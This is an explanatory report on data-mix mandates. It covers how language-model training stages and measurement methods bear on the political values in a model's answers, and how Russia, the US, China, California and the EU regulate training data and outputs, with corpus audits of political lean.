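# Data-mix mandates as a way of steering the values of language models

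## How models are trained and how their values are measured

A data-mix mandate is a legal or contractual rule that fixes or limits the data mix a developer uses to train a language model, meaning the shares of the training text that come from each language, country and type of source. For example, a law might require at least 30 per cent of the text to be in the national language. A mandate that sets a minimum or maximum share is called a corpus quota.

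One motive for data-mix mandates is political. Chatbots answer questions about immigration, taxes and national history, and their answers often lean one way. A model gets its language and facts from its training text, so a government that dislikes the lean may try to change the text. Changing the text may not change the values in the answers, because training has several stages, and a developer can obey a rule about the first stage and then shape the answers in a later one with far less data. A government could also leave the data unregulated and judge the model by its answers, which is an output test. Either way, somebody has to measure the model's values, which is difficult.

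### From web pages to an assistant

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, training lowers

$$-\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

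The intuition behind a data-mix mandate is that a model reproduces the slant of its training text, even though nothing in the training formula refers to truth or politics. If four in five continuations of "the new tax is" in that text are hostile, a model that predicts well will put about four-fifths of its probability on hostile continuations.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because the data for every stage is public. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on about 5.9 trillion tokens. About 76 per cent came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The rest was mostly academic PDFs and computer code, with 0.04 per cent from Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

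The team began with an archive of 252.6 billion documents. Removing spam, adult sites, very short pages and pages not in English left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team then used a classifier, a small program that sorts text, to give each page a quality score. They had trained it with instructions, chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from an internet forum as good examples, and a sample of ordinary web text as bad ones, so the score measures how closely a page resembles the good examples. In one example of how the team used the scores, the bottom 40 per cent of pages on a topic are dropped and the top 5 per cent appear seven times.

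The team also sorted the pages into 24 topics, one of them politics. To choose each topic's share, they trained many tiny models on different mixes and used the results to predict which mix would do best on a set of benchmark tasks. The chosen mix had far more science and software than the web does. Its share of political pages was a by-product of the search for better scores. A mandate would therefore override part of a mix that the developer had already tuned for benchmark performance.

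Midtraining comes next and uses the same next-token objective on a smaller, more carefully selected corpus. Olmo 3 was midtrained on 100 billion tokens, then trained on another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, to handle long documents. More than half of the first 100 billion tokens came from datasets that the team labels synthetic, many of them written by other language models. One consists of Reddit discussions that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrote as multiple-choice questions.

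At this point the model is a base model, which continues the text it is given. If a user types a question, it may well continue with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in three steps.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is training on example questions paired with the answers the developer wants. Olmo 3 Think is the variant of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before it answers, and its smaller version was trained on 2.27 million such examples. Many of the answers came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, two models from Chinese companies. Ettinger and colleagues included a filter on values among the routine cleaning steps in post-training, removing reasoning texts with "Chinese political values" as well as those with too many Chinese characters.

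Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, with one marked as better. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. It measures this change against a frozen copy of the model, which limits how far the new version departs from it. Olmo 3 Think was trained on 200,000 pairs. In each, the better answer came from a large model and the worse one from a small model of the same family, so the answers differed mainly in competence. A developer could also build pairs that differ in political position.

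In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts. Most had results that could be checked, such as the answer to a sum or whether a piece of code passes its tests. About a fifth were general chat prompts, where another language model gave each answer a score between 0 and 1, so the result of training on them depends on which answers that model scores highly.

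The training stages differ enormously in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training of the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, about 0.7 per cent of all its training text. SmolLM3, a small open model from the company Hugging Face, had 8 trillion tokens of pretraining, 3.2 trillion of midtraining and 37.5 billion of post-training, which made post-training 0.3 per cent of the total. These shares are a poor guide to each stage's influence, because post-training text has the form of the exchanges users will have with the model, and no later training stage weakens its effect.

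### What "30 per cent of the data" means

A quota needs a unit, and the choice of unit greatly changes the measured share. For example, suppose a corpus has 30 Welsh web pages of 500 tokens each and 70 English pages of 1,500 tokens each. Because Welsh is scarce, the developer trains on the Welsh text four times and the English text once. Welsh then makes up 30% of the pages, 12.5% of the tokens in the corpus, and about 36% of the tokens processed in training.

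| Unit | Welsh | English | Welsh share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Unique tokens | 15,000 | 105,000 | 12.5% |
| Tokens seen in training | 60,000 | 105,000 | 36.4% |

The same corpus can meet a 30 per cent quota on two of these counts and fall far short on the other. Real corpora show similar gaps. In the pool of text from which Ettinger and colleagues drew, academic PDFs made up 1.0 per cent of the documents but 10.4 per cent of the tokens, because papers are long. They made up 13.6 per cent of the tokens used in training. Computer code rose from 1.5 per cent of the pool's tokens to 6.9 per cent of those used in training, because the team repeated it about three times over. If a legislator writes only "30 per cent of the data", the developer can pick the most convenient reading. The training stage matters too, because 30 per cent of the pretraining data is far more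 text than 30 per cent of the post-training data.

A page's language, country of origin and source type are separate properties, and a page can satisfy a rule about one while defeating the purpose of a rule about another. A report in English from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, is English by language, Chinese by origin and news by type. A Miami newspaper's article in Spanish helps to fill a Spanish-language quota but adds nothing from Spain. French Wikipedia has authors in Paris, Dakar and Montreal. Language is easy to identify, since a classifier can detect it from the text alone with little compute, and that is how the Olmo team kept only English. Country is much harder to identify, because neither the language nor the web address settles it. Synthetic text is even harder to assign to a country. If an American types a question in English and a Chinese model writes the answer in English,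 it isn't obvious which country's quota the answer should count towards.

### Measuring the values in a model's answers

Researchers cannot look up a model's values, so they infer them from its answers. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) defines a stance as the position an answer takes on an issue, which can be support, neutral or oppose. It defines a model's value on a topic as the average probability of each stance over many questions and many sampled answers. If the answers to questions about immigration average 50 per cent support, 40 per cent neutral and 10 per cent oppose, those three numbers are the model's value on immigration. "Expressed values" is the safer term, since the numbers describe a pattern of output and do not show whether anything like conviction produces it.

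The easiest way to collect stances is a multiple-choice survey, typically with five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers can treat the answers as numbers and compare them with opinion polls of people, but the format can distort the results. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) warns of acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it is, and therefore also collected free-text answers. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier work showing that models have more trouble producing "yes" than "no" in yes-or-no decisions. These two biases push in opposite directions, so one fixed correction cannot remove both.

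Voting-advice applications offer better raw material. These are websites that match voters with parties by asking for agreement or disagreement with concrete proposals. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, took 239 statements from such sites in seven European countries. One proposes free childcare for all parents on at least three days a week. To keep the wording from deciding the result, they used six versions of each statement, including a negation and a version with the meaning reversed, and combined them with twelve different instructions. They sampled 30 answers to each of the resulting 72 prompts, which makes 2,160 answers per statement. The score of model $m$ on policy $p$ is

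$$\text{Stance}(p,m) = \frac{1}{|J_p|} \sum_{j \in J_p} a_{p,j}\, r_{m,j},$$

where $J_p$ is the set of statements that bear on the policy, $r_{m,j}$ is the model's response on a scale from −1 (disagree) to 1 (agree), and $a_{p,j}$ is positive if agreement favours the policy and negative if it goes against it. A score near 1 or −1 means steady support or opposition. A score near 0 means that the answers swing back and forth, which is not the same thing as a moderate position, though the two are easy to confuse.

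The statements used in political tests reflect the politics of the country they were written for. In the study reported in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues gave popular chatbots a candidate test from the 2022 Danish general election. They placed the chatbots at or to the left of the centre of Danish politics, which is not where an American pollster would put the centre.

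Few people ask a chatbot to rate a proposal from one to five, so open questions are closer to ordinary use. But the replies have to be graded, and when there are thousands of them, the grader is usually another model. Bhatia and colleagues chose 550 value-laden questions, 50 on each of eleven topics, from a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries. They drew five answers to each from the model under study and had GPT-4o label the stances. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 and agreed with the labels 92 per cent of the time. That is good, but an error rate of 8 per cent could still hide a small difference between two models if most of the errors run one way. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* describes IssueBench, a test that comes closer to real use by relying on requests for help with writing. Its results also show persistent biases, which vary from issue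 to issue.

In a paired comparison, a judge sees two models' answers to the same question and says which is more slanted, which avoids the need for an absolute scale. When 10,007 Americans made 180,126 such judgements on answers from 24 models, they perceived nearly all of the models as left-leaning, and many Democrats shared that view. This measure of slant as Americans see it may be the right one for a law about what citizens perceive, but it doesn't transfer to another country.

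The choice of method can change where a model appears to stand politically. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight models in 14 languages with three ways of asking, and found that wording, language, answer format and manner of questioning could all move a model's position on the political map. Language was among the largest influences, especially on economic questions, partly because the economic score rested on only 18 questions and was noisy. Measures of gender bias have the same problem, and answer format can even reverse a ranking. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models and found that Mistral 7B had the most gender bias on closed questions but the least on open ones.

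Base models are the hardest models to measure, but they matter most for a data-mix mandate because they show the effect of pretraining before post-training. They often fail to answer at all, so Bhatia and colleagues put the cue "Response:" after each question to prompt an answer. Ceron and colleagues found no statistically significant stance on four of eight policy issues for Pythia-12B, an older base model, and on two of the eight for the base version of Olmo 3. Such a weak score may mean that the corpus left no clear lean, or that the model has a lean but can't follow the instructions well enough to show it. So when a stance grows stronger after post-training, some of the growth may come only from the model understanding the question better.

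### The Washington Post's test of chatbots

A 2026 dispute shows how much a test's format can affect the reported result. The Washington Post asked six models thirty political questions and recorded whether each answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80 per cent of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were exclusively left-leaning. The figure was 70 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50 for Arya, which the social network Gab markets as conservative, 43 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 40 for xAI's Grok 4.3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93 per cent of the time. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* quotes the Post's conclusion that chatbots have "clear political leanings" at odds with their makers' promises.

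The objection concerns the instructions that went with the questions. The Post told the models to write no more than 30 words, at the level of a ninth-grade pupil, without the first person and without a title for "the essay". A critic reran the test on two of the models and took the restrictions away step by step. The share of exclusively left-leaning answers fell at each step:

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
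|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Rerun without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| The same, without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

When the rerun used the Post's instructions, its results were close to the original (38.0 per cent for Claude). The critic's grading model matched 178 of the newspaper's 180 labels, so the grading does not explain the gap. The word "essay" may also have mattered, perhaps because essays usually argue for one side, but that effect was within the margin of error.

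The last row of the table changes which questions are included, whereas the earlier rows change only how they are asked. It drops questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, and keeps those where at least 30 per cent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans the right-leaning one. There is a good case for this, because most conservatives do not want a war of conquest either, so a model that argues against one has not taken the left's side. (Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour, which counts as balance under the Post's method.) But the changes in format alone account for the fall from 80 to 34 per cent.

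The Post's result still has some merit. Gemini gave both sides almost every time under the same 30-word limit, so the limit did not force models to give one-sided answers. GPT-5.5 stayed well to the left of Claude with and without the instructions. When the critic graded the answers for any preference at all, 72.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers on the live disputes showed some leftward preference, against 29.5 per cent of Claude's. Most of those answers still presented right-leaning arguments fairly. A count of one-sided answers misses this kind of lean, because a model that always set out both cases and always chose the left-wing policy would get a perfect score for balance.

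No version of the test shows where a model's lean comes from. The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left on many topics because it shares training data with other chatbots, or even learned from their outputs. Grok gave only right-leaning arguments on trans rights, in line with the public position of its owner, Elon Musk, and The Decoder takes this as a sign of deliberate intervention. Both explanations are plausible, but they are guesses based only on Grok's answers. Testing them would require examining or changing the training data.

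## What governments have required of training data

Governments have written four kinds of rules that could affect the values in a model's answers. Three apply to the training data, and the fourth, an output test, applies only to the answers.

| Kind of rule | What the developer must do | Main example | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota or exclusion by origin | Use, or leave out, text from particular countries or in particular languages | Russia's draft law of March 2026 | None, because the government dropped the condition |
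| Limit on forbidden content | Keep illegal or harmful text out of the corpus | China's security requirements for generative AI | A recommended standard that supports a binding assessment |
| Disclosure duty | Publish a description of the data | California's AB 2013 and the EU's summary template | Binding |
| Output test | Produce answers that meet a standard | US federal procurement rules, and Russia's planned values assessment | A condition of federal contracts in the US, and of an official status in Russia |

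No government currently appears to require that a set share of training data come from a particular language, country or type of source. Lawmakers are familiar with such quotas from broadcasting. EU law requires video-on-demand services to reserve at least 30 per cent of their catalogues for European works, and France requires radio stations to play a minimum share of songs in French. The Russian draft came closest to a quota for training data, and on one reading it set the quota at 100 per cent.

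### Russia's draft of March 2026

On 18 March 2026 Russia's Ministry of Digital Development published a draft law on AI and invited comments until 15 April. The draft created two official statuses for large models, "sovereign" and "national". Developers could still train models on any data without either status. The draft put pressure on them to obtain one by offering favourable conditions, which it did not specify, and by letting the government decide where only models with a status could be used.

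Accounts differ on which status carried the condition about data. The headline of www1.ru's *The Ministry of Digital Development has published a draft law* connects Russian data with sovereign models, and so does its list of key points, but the body of the article applies the condition to national models too. Two law firms that summarised the draft settle the matter. BGP Litigation's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026) notes that the draft made no distinction between the two statuses and set identical requirements for both. KKMP's *Минцифры представило законопроект о регулировании искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026) gives one list for both:

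- all stages of development and training take place in Russia;
- Russian citizens and Russian legal entities develop, train and operate the model;
- training uses datasets that Russian citizens and Russian legal entities have formed in Russia.

The last condition is looser than the headlines suggested. Forming a dataset means collecting, filtering and packaging text, and the text can come from anywhere. On a literal reading, an engineer in Moscow who downloads Common Crawl, removes the spam and saves the result has formed a dataset in Russia, although most of the pages come from abroad. On that reading, the condition would have had almost no effect on the data mix.

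Most people read it more strictly. Soluyanov (2026), in *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a requirement to train exclusively on Russian data, which would be an origin quota of 100 per cent. Companies objected to this version, arguing that there was too little Russian-language text and that models would get worse. They also pointed out that Russia had no fully sovereign models, since most of its developers relied on foreign components and open datasets.

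The companies objected mainly on grounds of quality, not values, and in doing so they shifted from discussing Russian data to discussing Russian-language data. A rule on country of origin would have left developers with even less Russian text than a rule on language, because it would have excluded Russian writing from Kazakhstan, Israel and Germany. It would have admitted English-language pages from Russia, but there are far fewer of those.

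Lawyers, businesses and even organisations close to the government also attacked the draft as poorly written, according to Kuteynikov and Popovets's *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (2026). Different interest groups seemed to have written separate parts of it, and it gave officials wide new powers without solving the industry's legal problems. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also lists the presidential council on civil legislation among the critics.

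The government gave way on the data. By 21 May, as Soluyanov reports, a revised version let developers use any available datasets.

### What the Russian law requires instead

In June the government replaced the draft with a narrower bill about large models and state support for them. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed it in two days. President Putin signed it on 26 July as Federal Law 243-FZ, and its general provisions took effect on 1 September. The law covers models with at least a billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Many models small enough to run on a laptop would meet that threshold.

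The conditions for both statuses now concern the company, the computers and the answers. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) sets them out:

- The developer must be a Russian legal entity, and the Russian state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen without a second citizenship must control more than half of the votes in it.
- The data centres that process users' requests and store the data must be in Russia and belong to a Russian entity.
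- The model must have official confirmation that it complies with Russian legislation and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

A Russian company must also control a sovereign model at every stage and be able to reproduce its whole development, including training. This is the closest the law comes to a rule on training data. To repeat the training, the company must presumably keep the corpus, or at least an exact record of it, but the law does not restrict what the corpus contains.

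A national model may use foreign components with an open-source licence, as long as a Russian developer determines the model's essential characteristics. Several Russian companies already build on the weights of Chinese models, so a foreign company had chosen the pretraining data before they began work. ПРАЙМ's *Минцифры разработало документы о регулировании ИИ-моделей в России* (2026) reports that the ministry's proposed by-laws require training in Russia and the freedom to train the model further, even if this changes its behaviour. A developer could apparently meet those terms through post-training alone.

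The clauses on sovereign and national models take effect on 1 March 2027. Foreign models remain legal (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, 2026), but the government may name areas in which only sovereign or national models are allowed. The note accompanying the bill mentions state information systems. Systems that already use another model on 1 March 2027 can keep it until September 2032 if the data stays in Russia. The law provides for liability, but according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), the authorities had not yet set any specific penalties.

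### The planned values test

Russia therefore moved from a condition on training data to a test of a model's outputs. The March draft already had the beginnings of such a test, since it required the government to choose a body to assess conformity with values. Dmitry Grigorenko, the deputy prime minister responsible, was open about the purpose. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) quotes him as wanting "to give Russian AI its own color".

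Russian officials plan to turn a 2022 presidential decree's list of traditional values, among them patriotism, a strong family and the priority of the spiritual over the material, into a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). The test does not exist yet. In August Yandex, one of Russia's main AI developers, presented a concept to a government working group. CNews' *«Яндекс» создает тест для проверки ИИ на соответствие духовно-нравственным ценностям* (2026) describes a national dataset of test tasks with reference answers that could be used to compare models. Nobody had decided who would control the content. The industry proposed a joint commission of officials, companies and experts.

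That decision matters more than the wording of the law. The phrase "a strong family" does not determine how a model should answer a woman who asks whether to leave her husband, and patriotism is compatible with several views of a war. Whoever writes the reference answers will settle such questions and will also have to choose a format. The dispute over the Washington Post's test showed that removing a few instructions can cut a model's rate of one-sided answers by more than half, so a pass mark would mean little until the officials had specified the prompts as well.

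The procedure around the test has changed too. Kuteynikov and Popovets, citing the newspaper Vedomosti, write that under the plan as of August, developers would disclose the model's architecture and filters, accredited laboratories would test its answers and try to get past its safeguards, and the ministry would decide. BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026), also citing Vedomosti, reports that the test would be voluntary and that passing it would give access to state support and public contracts.

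On 27 November the ministry published draft by-laws that set out a longer approval process, according to Sostav.ru's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026). A laboratory first checks the model against the law and its "cultural context". The ministry proposes the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences as the laboratory. The developer then applies to the ministry, which checks the documents and asks the security agencies for their agreement. A government commission makes the final decision. The drafts are still open for comment, and the ministry wants the main provisions in force on 1 March 2027.

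The same package would give developers of sovereign and national models access to state data, apart from personal information and legally protected secrets, and let them request datasets that the official catalogues don't yet include. This is a gentler way of changing the data mix than the government's attempt in March to make developers use Russian datasets. How much it shifts a model's values will depend on what the catalogues hold, since weather readings and transport statistics contain little political opinion.

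The test, whatever it contains, will apply only to models whose developers seek a status. The Kremlin official Boris Rapoport told a congress of political consultants on 2 December that the state must quickly build its preferred ideology into AI, according to Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026). By his count, more than half of the Russians who use AI use foreign models.

### Ideological neutrality in US procurement

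The United States also has an output test, but it applies only to models the federal government buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Under "ideological neutrality", models should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into the outputs, except for judgments the user asked for or can readily see.

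The clause covers only what a company "intentionally" encodes. If a model leans left because the web pages in its corpus do, and nobody at the company planned it, the company seems to comply with that clause, although its model may still fall short of being a neutral tool. If the company then notices the lean and corrects it with a few thousand post-training examples, it makes a deliberate choice about political content. The order was surely not meant to discourage such corrections, but it gives no method for telling a correction from a new bias.

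In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies how to apply the order. Under its memorandum M-26-04, the two principles are a term of new contracts for language models, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable. Vendors supply, among other things, an acceptable-use policy, a way for users to report bad answers, and a summary of the model's training, risks and limits. An agency can ask for more, including information on how training and system prompts affect the outputs. Under the order, officials should avoid demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data where they can.

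Neither document sets a required data mix, a standard benchmark or a pass mark. But if an agency ends a contract because a vendor broke the principles and failed to correct the violation, the vendor pays the cost of taking the model out of service. A company that sells the government a separately tuned version can leave its public chatbot unchanged.

### China's rules on the corpus

China regulates training data and answers in the same binding rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to use data from lawful sources. Public-facing services that could influence opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

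The details are in TC260-003, a technical document that the national committee for information security standards published in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the main requirements for training data. The "T" in its name marks it as recommended, so a breach is not an offence in itself. But a developer who ignores it will struggle to show that a service is ready to be registered, which gives the standard much of the effect of a law.

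TC260-003 limits forbidden content source by source. The developer must assess each source before collecting text from it, and must not collect any if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or harmful. The same limit applies when the developer checks again after collection. For example, if a check of 1,000 articles from a news site finds 60 that break the rules, the developer can't use the other 940 either. The developer must then filter what remains and test the finished corpus. People examine a random sample of at least 4,000 items, of which at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. The developer then uses keyword searches and classifiers to check at least a tenth of the corpus, of which at least 98 per cent must be acceptable.

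The 5 per cent limit on forbidden material applies to content, but it can in effect exclude sources by origin. The forbidden material includes text that incites the subversion of state power, harms the national image or undermines national unity. A foreign newspaper that reports critically on the Chinese government could exceed the limit through its political coverage alone, while a domestic one almost certainly would not. The developer would then have to exclude the whole foreign newspaper, including its football reports.

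Another clause, which concerns the mix directly, requires the corpus to have several sources for each language, such as Chinese or English, and for each type of data, such as text or images. If the developer needs foreign material, it must combine foreign and domestic sources "reasonably". The clause sets no percentage, so a developer with nine foreign documents for every domestic one could defend the ratio as reasonable for a model that has to write good English and good code. The requirement for several sources is also weaker than it looks, because two state-run news sites count as two sources even if they print the same reports.

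China has a rule on the origin of training data but no quota, and its rules for a model's answers are much more exact. TC260-003 requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including violations of core socialist values. When the model is tested on a sample of at least 1,000 of them, at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions in a second bank, which holds questions it should not answer. A third bank holds questions it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese culture, history and the political system, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these. This limit stops a developer from passing the test with a model that avoids every political subject.

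The regulators evidently did not expect a clean corpus to produce acceptable answers by itself, since they also required three banks of questions afterwards.

### Disclosure in California and the EU

California's AB 2013 lets developers choose their training data and requires only that they describe it. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI systems available to the public in California have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence uses. It lists twelve items for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether any of the material is copyrighted, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

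The twelve items do not include the language or country of the text, and developers can give the number of data points as a general range. A developer could therefore comply fully without revealing whether Spanish made up 1 per cent of the corpus or 20 per cent.

The EU requires somewhat more. Article 53 of its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. It covers every stage from pretraining to post-training, so it includes the data used to teach a model how to answer, which a summary of pretraining alone would omit. Providers describe the languages in the data and name the main public datasets. For text they collected from the web themselves, they list the top 10 per cent of internet domains by the amount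 of content taken, with a shorter list for small companies.

The quantities are very rough. For text, the template offers three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining fall in the middle band, and so would a corpus a thousandth of that size. The template also doesn't require a percentage for each language. The list of domains is more useful for judging political slant because it shows which newspapers and forums supplied a lot of text, but it doesn't show how many times the developer repeated each one in training.

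The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. This makes the duty much stronger than anything in the Russian law so far, though it doesn't require providers to change any of the documents in the corpus.

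### What "representative" means in the EU's Article 10

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act regulates the composition of training data, though it is not a rule about culture or politics. It requires datasets to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It applies to high-risk systems, such as software for choosing job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or marking exams. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay.

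Article 10 requires training data to suit the system's intended purpose. The data must have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and must take account of where and in what setting it will be used. For example, a tool for screening job applications in Portugal may misjudge Portuguese nurses if its training examples all come from Swedish engineers. Article 10 obliges the company selling the tool to deal with that problem. It does not require the training text to reflect the opinions of Portuguese voters or to include a set share of text in Portuguese.

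General-purpose models have their own chapter of the Act, which requires providers to publish a summary but doesn't require them to use representative data. An ordinary chatbot therefore falls outside Article 10 unless its provider intends it for a high-risk use. Those uses include influencing the outcome of an election or how people vote, which would probably cover a campaign's tool for persuading undecided voters. A chatbot that leans to one side on taxes probably wouldn't qualify, because its provider doesn't intend it to influence votes.

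## What audits of training corpora show

A government that wants to change the politics of a training corpus first has to find out what they are. Nobody can read billions of documents, so researchers draw a sample, have a language model label each document, and count the labels.

### How to score a corpus

Ceron and colleagues did this for the corpora behind the Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia families of open models. They drew their samples with reservoir sampling, a method for collections too big to load at once. A program keeps the first $N$ documents it reads. After that, it adds document number $k$ to the sample with probability $N/k$, replacing a randomly chosen document already there. Every document therefore has the same chance of ending up in the sample.

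Sampling is unavoidable because labelling is slow. One graphics processor took about a day to label 100,000 documents, so it would need about 266 years to label the 9.7 billion documents that the Olmo team had after removing duplicates.

Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each sampled document as left, right or neutral. The team checked the models' labelling on 4,434 American news articles that people with political training had already rated. On its own, Qwen3.5 correctly labelled 73 per cent of the right-leaning articles but only 51 per cent of the left-leaning ones, and it usually labelled the rest neutral. The team therefore counted a document as left or right if one model gave it that label and the other called it neutral, but this method probably still undercounts left-leaning documents. The labels also reflect American politics, because the instructions tie left and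 right to Democratic and Republican views and give "estate tax" and "death tax" as telltale phrases.

A lean to the left or right is too coarse to compare with a model's answers, so a further step labels each document's stance on eight policy issues. If $S$ documents support a policy and $O$ oppose it, the corpus's stance score is

$$\frac{S - O}{S + O}.$$

The sample from RefinedWeb, the web corpus behind Falcon2, had 839 documents in favour of more environmental protection and 217 against. The score is (839 − 217) / (839 + 217) = 622 / 1,056, or about 0.59. With that many documents, random sampling could move the score by about 0.05 either way. Mislabelling is a bigger worry. On 200 documents that two people had also labelled, the stance classifier's precision, roughly the share of its labels that the people agreed with, averaged 77 per cent.

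The same sum gives these scores for all eight issues in RefinedWeb and in the Pile, the corpus behind Pythia:

| Policy | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Expanded welfare state | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.09 | −0.07 |
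| Law and order | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Restrictive financial policy (budget cuts) | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | −0.49 | −0.47 |

The score leaves out neutral documents and does not reflect volume. RefinedWeb scores 0.52 for a liberal society, based on 2,685 documents, and −0.09 on migration, based on 514, but the scores do not show that the first subject came up five times as often.

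### How far English corpora lean left

Most training text is not political. Ceron and colleagues found that, on average, about 5.4 per cent of pretraining documents and 2.5 per cent of post-training documents leaned left or right. If these documents are of average length, those shares would come to about 300 billion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining data and about one billion tokens of its post-training data.

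Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.7 to 2.6 times in the pretraining corpora. In Olmo 3's post-training data, the ratio was 6.3 for supervised fine-tuning and 4.5 for preference optimisation. Stances were also significantly stronger in the fine-tuning data than in the pretraining corpora on five of the eight issues. The post-training data contains much less political text than the pretraining corpora, but that text is more one-sided. The ratio for the preference data is harder to interpret, because a pair in which both answers lean left need not push the model in either direction.

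The size of the lean is less certain than its direction. The first version of the study, which used Olmo 2's data and a different labelling model, reported ratios between roughly 3 and 12. The team's check by news outlet adds little, because their list had 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones. Pages from the left-leaning outlets made up 1.34 per cent of RefinedWeb and pages from the right-leaning ones 0.22 per cent. If every outlet had supplied the same number of pages, the left would have had 79 per cent of the pages from listed outlets. Its actual share in three corpora was 80 to 86 per cent.

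A separate audit of C4, an older and widely used web corpus, had similar results on social questions. In *From Data to Model in Bias*, Jaebeom You and colleagues (2026) had a language model label texts on 15 contested topics while playing several personas, so that no single viewpoint decided the label. They used equivalence testing, which checks whether a distribution is close enough to even to count as balanced. An ordinary significance test can't show that a distribution is balanced, because it may miss an imbalance when the sample is small. C4 leaned clearly left on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, while economic topics were fairly balanced.

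The economic result is hard to reconcile with the table above, in which documents opposing free-market policy outnumber those supporting it by almost three to one. C4 and RefinedWeb both consist of filtered pages from Common Crawl, so a real difference of that size would be surprising. The two teams probably defined "economic" differently, or their classifiers applied the label differently. A regulator checking whether a corpus was balanced on economics could get either answer, depending on the method chosen.

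### Whether models take after their own corpora

If the training text sets a model's values, the model's stances should resemble those of its corpus. Ceron and colleagues compared the two over the eight issues and found an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For the base version of Olmo 3, the correlation was 0.91 or 0.92, depending on whether they compared it with the pretraining or the midtraining corpus. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's correlation with the fine-tuning data was 0.96. The model therefore had its lean before post-training, although part of the midtraining corpus came from other companies' finished chatbots and could have passed on their lean.

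The test is weak because it covers only eight issues. The 95 per cent interval for the correlation between Falcon2 and RefinedWeb runs from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia and the Pile, the correlation is 0.66 and the interval includes zero, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers. Also, five of the seven pairs of model and dataset in the average come from Olmo 3.

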